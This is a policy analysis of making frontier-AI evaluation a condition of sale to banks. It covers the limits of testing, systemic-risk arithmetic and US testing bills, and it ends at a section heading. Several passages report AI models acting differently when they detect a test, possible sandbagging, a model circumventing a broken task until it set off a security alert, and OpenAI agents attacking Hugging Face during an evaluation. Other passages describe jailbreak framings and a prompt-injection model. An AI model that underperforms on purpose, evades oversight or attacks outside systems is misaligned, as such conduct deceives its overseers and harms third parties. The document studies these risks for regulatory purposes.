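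The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly identified its purpose in their reasoning, they respected the warnings 61.3% of the time. When they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions, they did so only 22.8% of the time. OpenAI's researchers could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study means that a model may behave worse in a test than in real use, as well as better.

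A model could also deliberately do worse on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report describes how a model might hide a dangerous ability so that it is more likely to be released or is monitored less. The report presents this as a possibility, not as something Anthropic has caught a model doing on a large scale.

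More realistic tests would help but are hard to build. In April, UK AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where the agent was running, but it still identified the institute by name. OpenAI says that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

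At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A binding rule would have to cover cases where the evaluator cannot reach a verdict. If the law treats them as fails, a developer may lose a sale because the testers' methods were inadequate, but treating them as passes would favour models that are good at spotting tests.

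### Faulty tasks, prompts and budgets

Some evaluation results are wrong because the test is faulty. AISI once set up a cyber task incorrectly, so that no model could solve it. The model being tested tried so persistently to get around the obstacle that it set off a security alert. The score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure on a task that was too hard. AISI warns that such bugs, poor prompts and missing tools can all make a model look weaker than it is.

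A test may also become too easy. AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

An evaluation's result also depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, at the current frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of cyber task that a model could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

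If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. But on a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, probably because extra effort helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can with code. A law could require evaluators to publish scores at several budgets, so that readers can see whether scores have levelled off.

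Evaluators in different countries make these choices differently. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the British and American institutes lack common standards. If each country set its own rule, a clearing house in London and a bank in New York could receive different verdicts on the same model even if neither institute made a mistake.

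### What 10,000 clean trials leave open

Even a perfect test covers only a sample of what a model will do. Suppose that a model fails at a true rate *p*, and that testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

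By what statisticians call the rule of three, 10,000 trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000. If a bank's agents take a million comparable actions a day, the test cannot rule out about 300 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

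Rare failures are easy to miss in an evaluation. If a model fails once in 100,000 actions, a test with 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of finding no failures. A bank that used the model for a million actions a day would have about ten failures a day.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and either condition may fail. If testers produce 10,000 trials by rewording 100 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, they have in effect run only 100 trials. The bound then rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Trials written when markets are calm may not include the unusual instructions that arrive during a panic. If the model detects that it is being tested, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

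Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for inputs that make a model fail. Raconteur reports on an exercise in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful results, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model failed at least once. A random sample of ordinary requests would have suggested a much lower rate.

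### From the model to the bank's system

What a failure costs depends on what the bank has built around the model. Suppose that an agent in a payments department reads *N* outside emails a day, and that a share *q* of them contain planted instructions. Let *f* be the share of these instructions that the model follows, and *c* the share of the resulting payments that the bank's controls stop. The expected number of bad payments a day is

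$$N \times q \times f \times (1-c)$$

In a hypothetical example, a bank's agent reads 100,000 emails a day, of which 0.1% are malicious. The model follows 2% of the planted instructions, and the bank's controls stop 90% of the resulting payments. The bank would then lose about one payment every five days. Without the controls, it would lose two a day. If the agent read only the bank's own ledger, the number of lost payments might be close to zero.

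A test before sale can estimate only *f*, and only for the kinds of planted instruction that the testers thought of. The bank determines most of the rest. It may also change *f*, because the prompts and tools it adds can make a model easier or harder to manipulate.

PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* makes the same point about the American government's tests. It advises banks to ask whether the version on sale is the one the government tested, and whether a significant upgrade leads to another review.

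The two Mythos Preview results show why it matters which version was tested. AISI noted that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what frontier models can do, even without a new release. A bank that rents a model through the developer's servers may not notice when the version changes. Any legal approval would therefore have to specify the exact version it covers and when an update requires a new test.

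### Tests made from a bank's own work

The closer a test is to the bank's actual work, the less a reader has to infer about how the model will perform there. The Nigerian study by Uduimoh and colleagues, for example, uses bank alerts and fraud messages instead of general questions. They reviewed four widely used safety benchmarks and found that only one, HarmBench, had a category for fraud. HarmBench tests whether a model will write harmful material, so it cannot show whether a model mistakes genuine messages for scams.

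The SafeAlert test covers eight types of fraud, including fake bank alerts, loan scams and the takeover of a customer's phone number. Of its 150 messages, 66 are safe, 26 are suspicious and 58 are scams. A specialist in Nigerian financial security checked every label. This mattered most for the safe messages, since local banks routinely send alerts that look odd to an outsider. A general evaluator in London or Washington would probably have mislabelled some of them.

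The 160 prompts for fraudulent material either made the request directly or presented it as education, fiction or an internal test. Presenting a request in these ways is a known method of getting around a model's refusals, and a developer's general tests may include some of them. The bank learns more from these prompts because they use the names and procedures of institutions its customers know.

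GPT-4o mini got 54 of 66 legitimate messages wrong, an error rate of 81.8%. That sample is large enough to establish a serious problem but too small to distinguish a 75% error rate from an 85% one. Such mistakes cost money even when there is no fraud. Uduimoh and colleagues cite a British government algorithm that marked more than 200,000 housing benefit claims as high risk over three years. Two-thirds of those claims proved legitimate, and the unnecessary checks cost about £4.4 million.

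In July 2025, an international group of government institutes reported on a joint test of AI agents that covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Early in 2026, UK AISI published a method for measuring how much language models can help with three complex types of fraud and cybercrime. The British method concerns what criminals might do with a model, so it is more useful to a bank's fraud department than to the staff who decide whether to let an agent handle payments. SafeAlert does not settle that decision either, because it tests how models write and sort messages. A bank would need to watch an agent work through realistic payments, some of them fraudulent, in a copy of the bank's own system.

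### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

One well-documented success can establish that a model has a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step takeover of a test network three times, and failures on other attempts could not show that it was unable to do so. The evaluators still had to check the transcripts for cheating and limit their claims to the kind of network the test represented. But doubts about small budgets, weak prompts and sandbagging do not weaken the finding, because each would make the score understate the model's real ability.

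Developers already act on evidence of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company treats all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and has added safeguards accordingly. An official could reasonably act on a confirmed finding too, by requiring stronger safeguards or delaying a sale to banks. The developer could contest the finding by pointing to a flaw in the test, and experts could examine that claim.

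Showing that a danger is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. Evaluators must assume that they found everything the model can do, that it did not deliberately underperform, that their trials resembled the bank's work, and that nobody will change the model or the tools around it. Any of these assumptions can be wrong without the score showing it. A narrow danger is easier to rule out. If an agent has no technical means of making a payment, a bank can be fairly sure it will not make one, but that confidence comes from the system's design, not the model's test results.

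METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model could have learned to evade detection. It found some comfort in Sol's open misbehaviour, since OpenAI had noticed it and passed on reports of incidents. METR thinks that a traditional test before deployment cannot establish whether a model is evading detection, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

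UK AISI has more experience with these tests than almost any other public body. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that AISI wants to help industry develop better ones without seeking to mandate requirements. This position partly reflects AISI's role, and a legislature could still make evaluation compulsory. But a pass today could certify at most that a named version of a model, with stated tools and a stated budget, did not show a particular danger in a given number of trials.

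## Which threats to the financial system a condition of sale would reach

Frontier models could damage the financial system in four ways. Criminals or hostile states could use a model to attack banks. A model inside a bank could fail, for example by sending payments to the wrong accounts. Many institutions that rely on the same model could fail or make similar trades at the same time. And a supplier could suddenly stop providing a model that banks depend on. A law that made evaluation a condition of sale to large banks would affect some of these threats much more than others, and it would do least about the one that most worries the authorities.

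### What the authorities rank first

In the summer of 2026 the FSB's chair, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the Bank of England all put cyberattack first.

In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned about both frontier models and a disorderly fall in markets. According to the FSB, the most immediate concern is how these models may affect cyber risk. Bailey feared that they could undermine confidence across the whole system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that he also wrote that many countries lack procedures for overseeing how developers build and release such models.

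Supporters of a condition of sale can cite the letter, because Bailey asked authorities to prioritise safe and responsible release. But the "appropriate steps" he wants them to take could range from a voluntary agreement to a licence. He also asked for things that testing a model cannot provide, such as the ability to rebuild a bank's critical systems from empty machines after an attack.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. In the Bank of England's half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, cyber risk is again "the most immediate concern", while AI in payments and trading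 is a less immediate and sometimes more speculative one.

The European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England both rely on UK AISI's simulated company networks. The Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) reports that models released at the end of 2025 completed, on average, only 34% of the 32-step network that Mythos Preview later took over. The Bank of England adds evidence from real software. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source programs and had reported 1,596 of them to the programs' maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

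The two bodies interpret this evidence differently. The ESRB says frontier models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, and expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term. The Bank of England points out that nobody was defending AISI's networks, so the tests do not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank. It thinks the outcome depends on how fast the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how quickly firms repair their software. The Bank's reading is closer to what AISI measured, and the ESRB itself acknowledges that there is little data on how these models perform in the real world.

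### Attackers do not buy through the bank's contract

A condition of sale applies when a developer supplies a bank, but a criminal who wants to rob the bank gets the model some other way. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) lists leaks, theft, independent development and open access as likely routes. The Bank of England adds hijacked customer accounts and ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

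A condition of sale would reach open-weight models least, because anyone can download one without a contract. The Bank of England cites evidence that these models may lag the best closed models by only four to eight months, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, so they could become dangerous in practice before they fully catch up. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, a downloadable model of similar ability would appear between August and early December 2026. The Bank concludes that limits on access give defenders time but are unlikely to prevent misuse indefinitely.

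Time matters because defenders have more work to do than attackers. When a researcher finds a flaw, the software's maker usually gets 90 days to repair it before the researcher publishes the details. Once the repair is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack firms that have not yet installed the repair. The ESRB expects models to cut the time firms have to install it from weeks to hours. Banks normally test each repair first, since a faulty one can bring down the system it was meant to protect. If hundreds of urgent repairs arrive at once, a bank has to leave some flaws unrepaired or test less carefully and risk an outage even without an attack.

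Evaluating the models that banks buy does little to address these threats. Faster repair, better recovery and early access for defenders would do more, which is why the ECB told the largest euro-area banks to draw up action plans by 31 October.

A condition of sale could help protect a bank from one kind of attack, in which someone plants an instruction to turn the bank's own agent against it, because evaluators can measure how readily a model follows such instructions before the bank connects it to anything. It would not protect the bank from attacks that use a model somebody else has.

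### Failures inside one bank

A model can also fail without any attacker. The Bank of England cites IMF work on the mismatch between probabilistic AI systems, which may produce different results from the same request, and payment systems, which need predictable and legally certain results. If an agent misreads an invoice and pays €90,000 instead of €9,000, the bank has to establish who authorised the payment, whether it can be reversed and how to cover the missing cash in the meantime.

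A test before sale can reduce the part of this risk that comes from the model. Evaluators could give the model thousands of invoices and count how many amounts it gets wrong, and a developer that wanted to sell to large banks would have a reason to reduce those errors. The rest of the risk depends on how the bank uses the model.

Banks also do not always know where they use AI. The ESRB says it is difficult for an institution to track models in customer services, internal agents and links with other companies. A condition limited to direct sales could therefore leave gaps that banks do not notice.

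A supervisor who made a bank test its own system might achieve almost as much as a condition on the developer would, if the failure were confined to that bank. The argument for testing the model centrally is much stronger when several banks could fail together.

### Ten banks and one shared flaw

Imagine ten banks that each have a 2% chance every year of a serious AI failure. These figures are purely illustrative, as are the others in this example, because nobody has measured the real rates. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same year is

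$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{10-k}\approx 0.0000007$$

or about 7 in 10 million. Supervisors could reasonably ignore it.

Now suppose that half of each bank's risk comes from one flaw in a model that all ten use. In any year there is a 1% chance that the flaw brings down all ten banks, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and each bank has a further chance of about 1% of failing for unrelated reasons. Each bank still fails about once in 50 years, and the average number of failures per year is still 0.2. But the chance that five or more fail together is now about 1 in 100, more than 13,000 times as high as when the banks failed independently. An examiner who looked at the banks one at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

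A test helps if it catches the flaw and the developer then repairs it or does not sell the model to the banks. Let *t* be the share of common flaws that the test catches, and *B* the chance that five or more banks fail for unconnected reasons, which is only about 1 in 40 million. The chance that at least five fail is then

$$0.01(1-t) + \bigl[1-0.01(1-t)\bigr]B$$

| Share of common flaws caught | Each bank's yearly risk | Chance that five or more fail together |
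|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | about 1.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 90% | about 1.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | about 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

A rule could instead require every bank to test its own system, with no central test of the model. If those tests remove 90% of each bank's own faults, each bank's risk also falls to about 1.1%. But the chance of five banks failing together stays at 1 in 100, because the shared flaw remains. The central test reduces each bank's risk by the same amount and makes joint failure ten times less likely.

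This comparison makes the pessimistic assumption that the flaw defeats every bank's own controls. If each bank had a 60% chance of stopping the flaw, independently of the others, five or more would fail in about 37% of the years in which it struck, so the chance of a joint failure would drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 270. Banks that bought their controls from the same vendor would get less protection, because those controls would tend to fail together.

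The table also shows that even a test that catches 99% of common flaws leaves joint failure more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the banks' failures were independent. Evaluators will probably catch the flaws that are easiest to find first. A flaw that appears only during a market panic could get through, and that is when joint failure would do the most damage.

A condition of sale could increase the danger if it led more banks to use the same model. Suppose the ten banks used ten unrelated models, and a slow approval process pushed them all to switch to the first model to pass. With a test that caught 90% of common flaws, the chance of a joint failure would rise from 7 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The change would be smaller for real banks because they already share a handful of suppliers. Officials who approve models would still need to monitor how many banks choose the same one.

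Using more than one model makes it more likely that some banks fail but less likely that all of them do. If ten banks used the same model, and it had a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, the chance that all ten fail would be 1 in 100. If five of them used a second model with its own independent 1% chance, the chance that at least five fail would rise to about 2 in 100, while the chance that all ten fail would drop to 1 in 10,000. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the financial system could survive losing five banks.

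In one of the Bank of England's three scenarios, large firms strengthen their defences, but a compromise or precautionary shutdown at a common supplier disrupts several of them at once. The supplier need not be an AI developer. It could be a small company that manages computers for several banks, or a telephone network. Testing frontier models before banks buy them would not find a weakness in that company or network, so the condition of sale would address only part of what the Bank fears. The Bank gives no probability for any of its scenarios.

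### Models that trade alike

Institutions can also harm each other without any of their systems breaking down. If their models all respond to the same news with a signal to sell, the institutions will sell together and push the price down further. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models how this might happen.

In the model, some investors follow AI systems and others rely on people. Each AI system's estimate of an asset's value contains an error of its own and an error it shares with all the other AI systems, because they learned from similar data. With many investors, the separate errors cancel out but the shared error remains. If the shared error makes the estimates too pessimistic, the investors who follow AI systems sell together and the price falls. The lower price makes the pessimism partly correct, because a company whose securities have fallen finds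 it harder to borrow. The AI systems later train on the new prices and become still more pessimistic.

Three quantities determine how strong the effect is: the share of investors that use AI (*φ*), the correlation between their signals (*ρ*) and the strength of the feedback from prices to real values (*β*). Meng and Chen combine them with *λ′*, the amount by which an order moves the price:

$$r = \frac{\varphi\,\rho\,\beta}{\lambda'} \qquad\qquad M = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

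*M* is the factor by which AI enlarges the losses in extreme events. Setting *φ* at 0.70, *ρ* at 0.60 and *β* at about 0.28 gives an *r* between 0.15 and 0.35. *M* is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so extreme losses are 18% to 54% larger than they would be without AI.

This range comes from a calibrated model, and nobody has observed such losses. It depends heavily on the feedback. If *β* were zero, *M* would be 1, and shared signals would make prices more volatile without multiplying the losses. Meng and Chen estimate *β* from how long gaps between prices and underlying values persist, which they acknowledge does not establish what causes the gaps. Their claim that the danger accelerates as more investors adopt AI is also hard to interpret, because it depends on *λ′* falling. They describe this as a loss of market depth, but a market is normally deeper when orders move the price less.

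Meng and Chen tested whether investors' portfolios are becoming more alike, using the quarterly reports that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They measured similarity on a scale from 0, where two portfolios have nothing in common, to 1, where they hold the same shares in the same proportions. The average rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the period to the end of 2022, and the overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. But the growth of index funds and of a few huge technology companies could have produced the same pattern, and the comparison ends before today's frontier models existed. Meng and Chen had no trading records to show how prices move within a day, which is where a crash would show up, and used figures generated by their model instead.

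The Bank of England finds that trading firms so far use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, programming and surveillance rather than for autonomous trading. In Project Logos, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements to observe how agents based on language models behave together when they manage portfolios in a simulated market.

Evaluators could borrow that method by running many copies of a model in a simulated market and measuring how often they sell at the same time. Halving the correlation in Meng and Chen's formula, with nothing else changed, would reduce the extra losses to between about 8% and 21%. But it is hard to say what result should count as a fail, because a model that correctly advises everyone to sell a bad bond has no defect. The harm comes from how many investors follow the advice. Many of those investors are hedge funds, which a rule for systemically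 important institutions would probably leave out. For this threat, the simulation would be more useful to a supervisor who wants to limit how much trading depends on one model than to an official who has to approve or refuse a sale.

### When the supplier disappears

European authorities already have an example of losing an AI supplier. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to its models, which effectively halted Project Glasswing, according to the ESRB. European institutions had only just begun to get access, and some EU countries had none. The US government later lifted the restrictions, but the ESRB concluded that EU institutions cannot count on early access to future models. All but one of the leading AI providers used by the financial sector are headquartered outside the EU.

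An evaluation before sale can establish that a model works, but not that its supplier will still provide it next year. A bankruptcy, a long outage or an order from a foreign government would cut off access even to a model that had passed every test. To protect itself, a bank needs another way to do the work, such as a second model or staff who can do it by hand.

The condition would also create a new risk of disruption, because every listed institution would have to stop using a model at about the same time if officials discovered a flaw and withdrew their approval. Officials would have to weigh that disruption against the danger of leaving the model in place, which they could do only if they knew which institutions depended on it and for what.

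Suddenly losing access to a model would hurt banks most if they relied on it for their defence. Even in its most favourable scenario, the Bank of England expects firms to depend more on a handful of AI providers to find and repair flaws. An export ban could deprive a bank of that help overnight, while criminals kept using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

### Harm before any sale

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of the agents' cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to itself and the world, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

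A condition of sale could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not sold them. If the victim had been a payment system instead of Hugging Face, a model that no bank had been offered could have seriously damaged the financial system. Only a rule about how developers train and test models internally would apply at that stage.

The breach happened during a cyber evaluation, and the condition would require more evaluations of that kind. Each one gives a capable model a reason to attack something, in an environment that may be badly built. A law that made these tests compulsory would therefore also need to set standards for containing the model.

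### What remains of the case

Opponents can object that attackers, whom the authorities rank as the top threat, could still get their models elsewhere, so a legislature that adopted the condition might wrongly believe it had dealt with AI risk in finance.

Supporters can reply that the condition is meant to reduce failures inside banks and failures that banks share, and that it is worth having even if attackers are the main threat. This is a fair answer, but it means giving up some of the best-known evidence for acting quickly, because the alarm over Mythos in April was about attackers, and so was most of what the authorities published that summer. For shared failures inside banks, supporters have a few scenarios and a sound argument from probability, but no measurement of how likely such a failure is.

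They can also claim an indirect benefit against attackers. If evaluators found that a new model could break into a common type of banking software, they could warn every bank that used it, including banks that never intended to buy the model. Because open-weight models are four to eight months behind, banks could also estimate roughly when criminals might be able to do the same, and repair the software before then.

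Such warnings do not require a condition of sale. Project Glasswing found thousands of flaws without one, and UK AISI has published results on models it tested by agreement. A condition would make testing somewhat more certain, which matters more now that the institute reportedly cannot count on access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But it would produce no warning about a model that its developer never offered to a large bank, even though criminals may be just as interested in it. A rule covering every frontier model would give defenders more complete information, but hospitals and software companies would also have to wait for new models.

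## Who would test, how long it would take and who could refuse

American politicians and AI companies have proposed at least seven schemes for testing frontier models. None was law in early December 2026, and none has a separate rule for banks. Anyone drafting a condition for selling models to large financial institutions would have to settle the same points as these schemes do, such as who does the testing, how long the developer waits and what counts as a fail.

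### Government testers and private ones

Two bills would assign testing to government bodies that already handle secrets. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would look for abilities that could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

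Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal prefer that the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, do the testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would let the department demand a model's code, training data and weights. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the department could change that definition only with Congress's approval. A developer that refused to take part could not lawfully release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

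The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on private testers. It uses the same training threshold, but its heaviest duties fall on developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would assess the company's whole system for managing catastrophic risk but would not have to approve each model before release.

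Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. According to Quartz (2026), that framework would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

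In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes a new institution modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and open-source developers. It would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, updated perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

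Two proposals in the Senate are less complete. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophe, but disagree about who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards, with continuous testing by both the government and outside groups. An aide told Roll Call that government specialists might test whether models can help with nuclear or biological weapons, while outsiders might test whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

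### What would justify a refusal

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes heavy fines but no standard that a model must meet before release. The Department of Energy would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the developer could release the model whatever the report contained. The bill also sets no deadline for the report, so it is unclear whether a developer that had submitted everything required would have to wait for the report before releasing the model.

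Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. This would give the NSA wide discretion over a product's design, limited mainly by its deadline for deciding.

The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold for suspending a model. The secretary of commerce could do so only if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then challenge it in court.

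Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold of harm, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before a model could be suspended. The model would stay in use during the case, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could be off the market while the two sides argued. The draft also gives the government less power than Anthropic's chief executive seemed to want in July, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his goal as an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day. The three grounds for suspension that Politico reported leave out AI that speeds up AI development, which is one of the four catastrophic risks in Anthropic's June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

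| Design | Who tests | Which models | Wait before release | Ground for stopping a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | "Covered" models, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Developer has not followed the NSA's recommendations | NSA, in effect |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No limit stated | Developer refuses to take part | Nobody rules on the test result |
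| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce, subject to the courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Very large models from the largest developers | None reported | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge |
| Hassabis's body | The body, with federal agencies | Models above set benchmark scores | Up to 30 days | Failing the assessment, once it is compulsory | The body, under federal oversight |
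| Senate draft | In dispute | The most advanced | Not settled | Government judges the model unsafe | Government, subject to the courts |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside groups | Models under federal standards | Testing is continuous | Not settled | Not settled |

Evaluators would struggle to prove that a danger is imminent. When Mythos Preview took over a practice network, the test showed that the model had the ability to do so, but not whether anyone was about to use it against a real network.

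The standard is also poorly suited to financial harm. The FRONTIER Act does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. It does cover theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so an agent's theft of $2 billion from customers' accounts could qualify. A day-long outage at a clearing house might not, even if banks that depend on the clearing house ran short of cash, because no one's property would necessarily be damaged or lost.

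### Where the proposals stand

The American AI Security Act is before two House committees. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and had gone no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, was still in committee in the autumn. Anthropic's draft is still a private document. No member of Congress has introduced it under the company's name, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as early. Cantwell's framework has no legislative text.

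Semafor thought the Senate negotiators' draft was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Thune was still working on the draft in October. Hassabis told Axios in July that he hoped to have his proposed body running before the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that the administration was considering such a body under the SEC, with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In September the White House instead announced the Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

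Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

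### What a month's wait costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from February 2024 to June 2026 the top model on its capabilities index kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about 60% of that time, and a 60-day review would exceed it.

If every competitor also has to wait 30 days, a developer does not lose 60% of the benefit of leading, because the next model arrives 30 days late too and the lead still lasts seven weeks. The developer suffers when its rivals avoid the review or get through it faster. Its customers lose either way, because they receive each improvement a month later.

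If the condition applied only to large banks, the public would get a new model on the first day, while JPMorgan would get it on day 30 and typically have 19 days before a better one appeared. With a 60-day review, the bank would usually receive a model about a week and a half after the public had got a better one. It would always be using a less capable model than the best one on public sale, which criminals targeting the bank could also buy.

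Much of this wait could overlap with work that has to happen anyway. If a review takes *d* days and the developer submits the model *s* days before it would otherwise be ready for release, the added delay is

$$\max(0,\; d - s)$$

If a developer submitted its model three weeks before the planned release, a 30-day review would delay the release by only nine days. But the reviewers would be testing an unfinished model, and safeguards are often among the last things a developer adjusts. A bank also needs time to test its own system. If it could start during the official review, the review might not lengthen a process that already takes a month.

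Defenders have the strongest claim to avoid the wait. Project Glasswing's first members found about 5,000 serious flaws a month, so delaying a similar model by a month would leave thousands of flaws undiscovered for a month longer. Repairs might be delayed by less, because where flaws are found faster than they can be checked and repaired, finding more of them earlier mostly adds to the backlog. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about only 7% of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source programs.

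A bill's definition of "deploy" can determine whether defenders may use a model before its release. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, to "deploy" a model means to give anyone access to it outside the developer's custody. If Mythos exceeded the bill's training threshold, Anthropic could not have shared it with any bank before complying. The FRONTIER Act's definition excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A bank's red team could therefore examine a model before release, but using the model to search the bank's own software for flaws looks more like use than evaluation. A clearer exemption would explicitly cover defensive work and set rules for keeping the model contained.

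Small banks seldom get into programmes of this kind, and a community bank has nobody to run such a model even if admitted. It depends on its software suppliers, so an exemption for defenders would help it more if those suppliers qualified too. After release, a small bank benefits from an official review it could never afford to conduct, provided officials publish the result.

### When the reviewer misses the deadline

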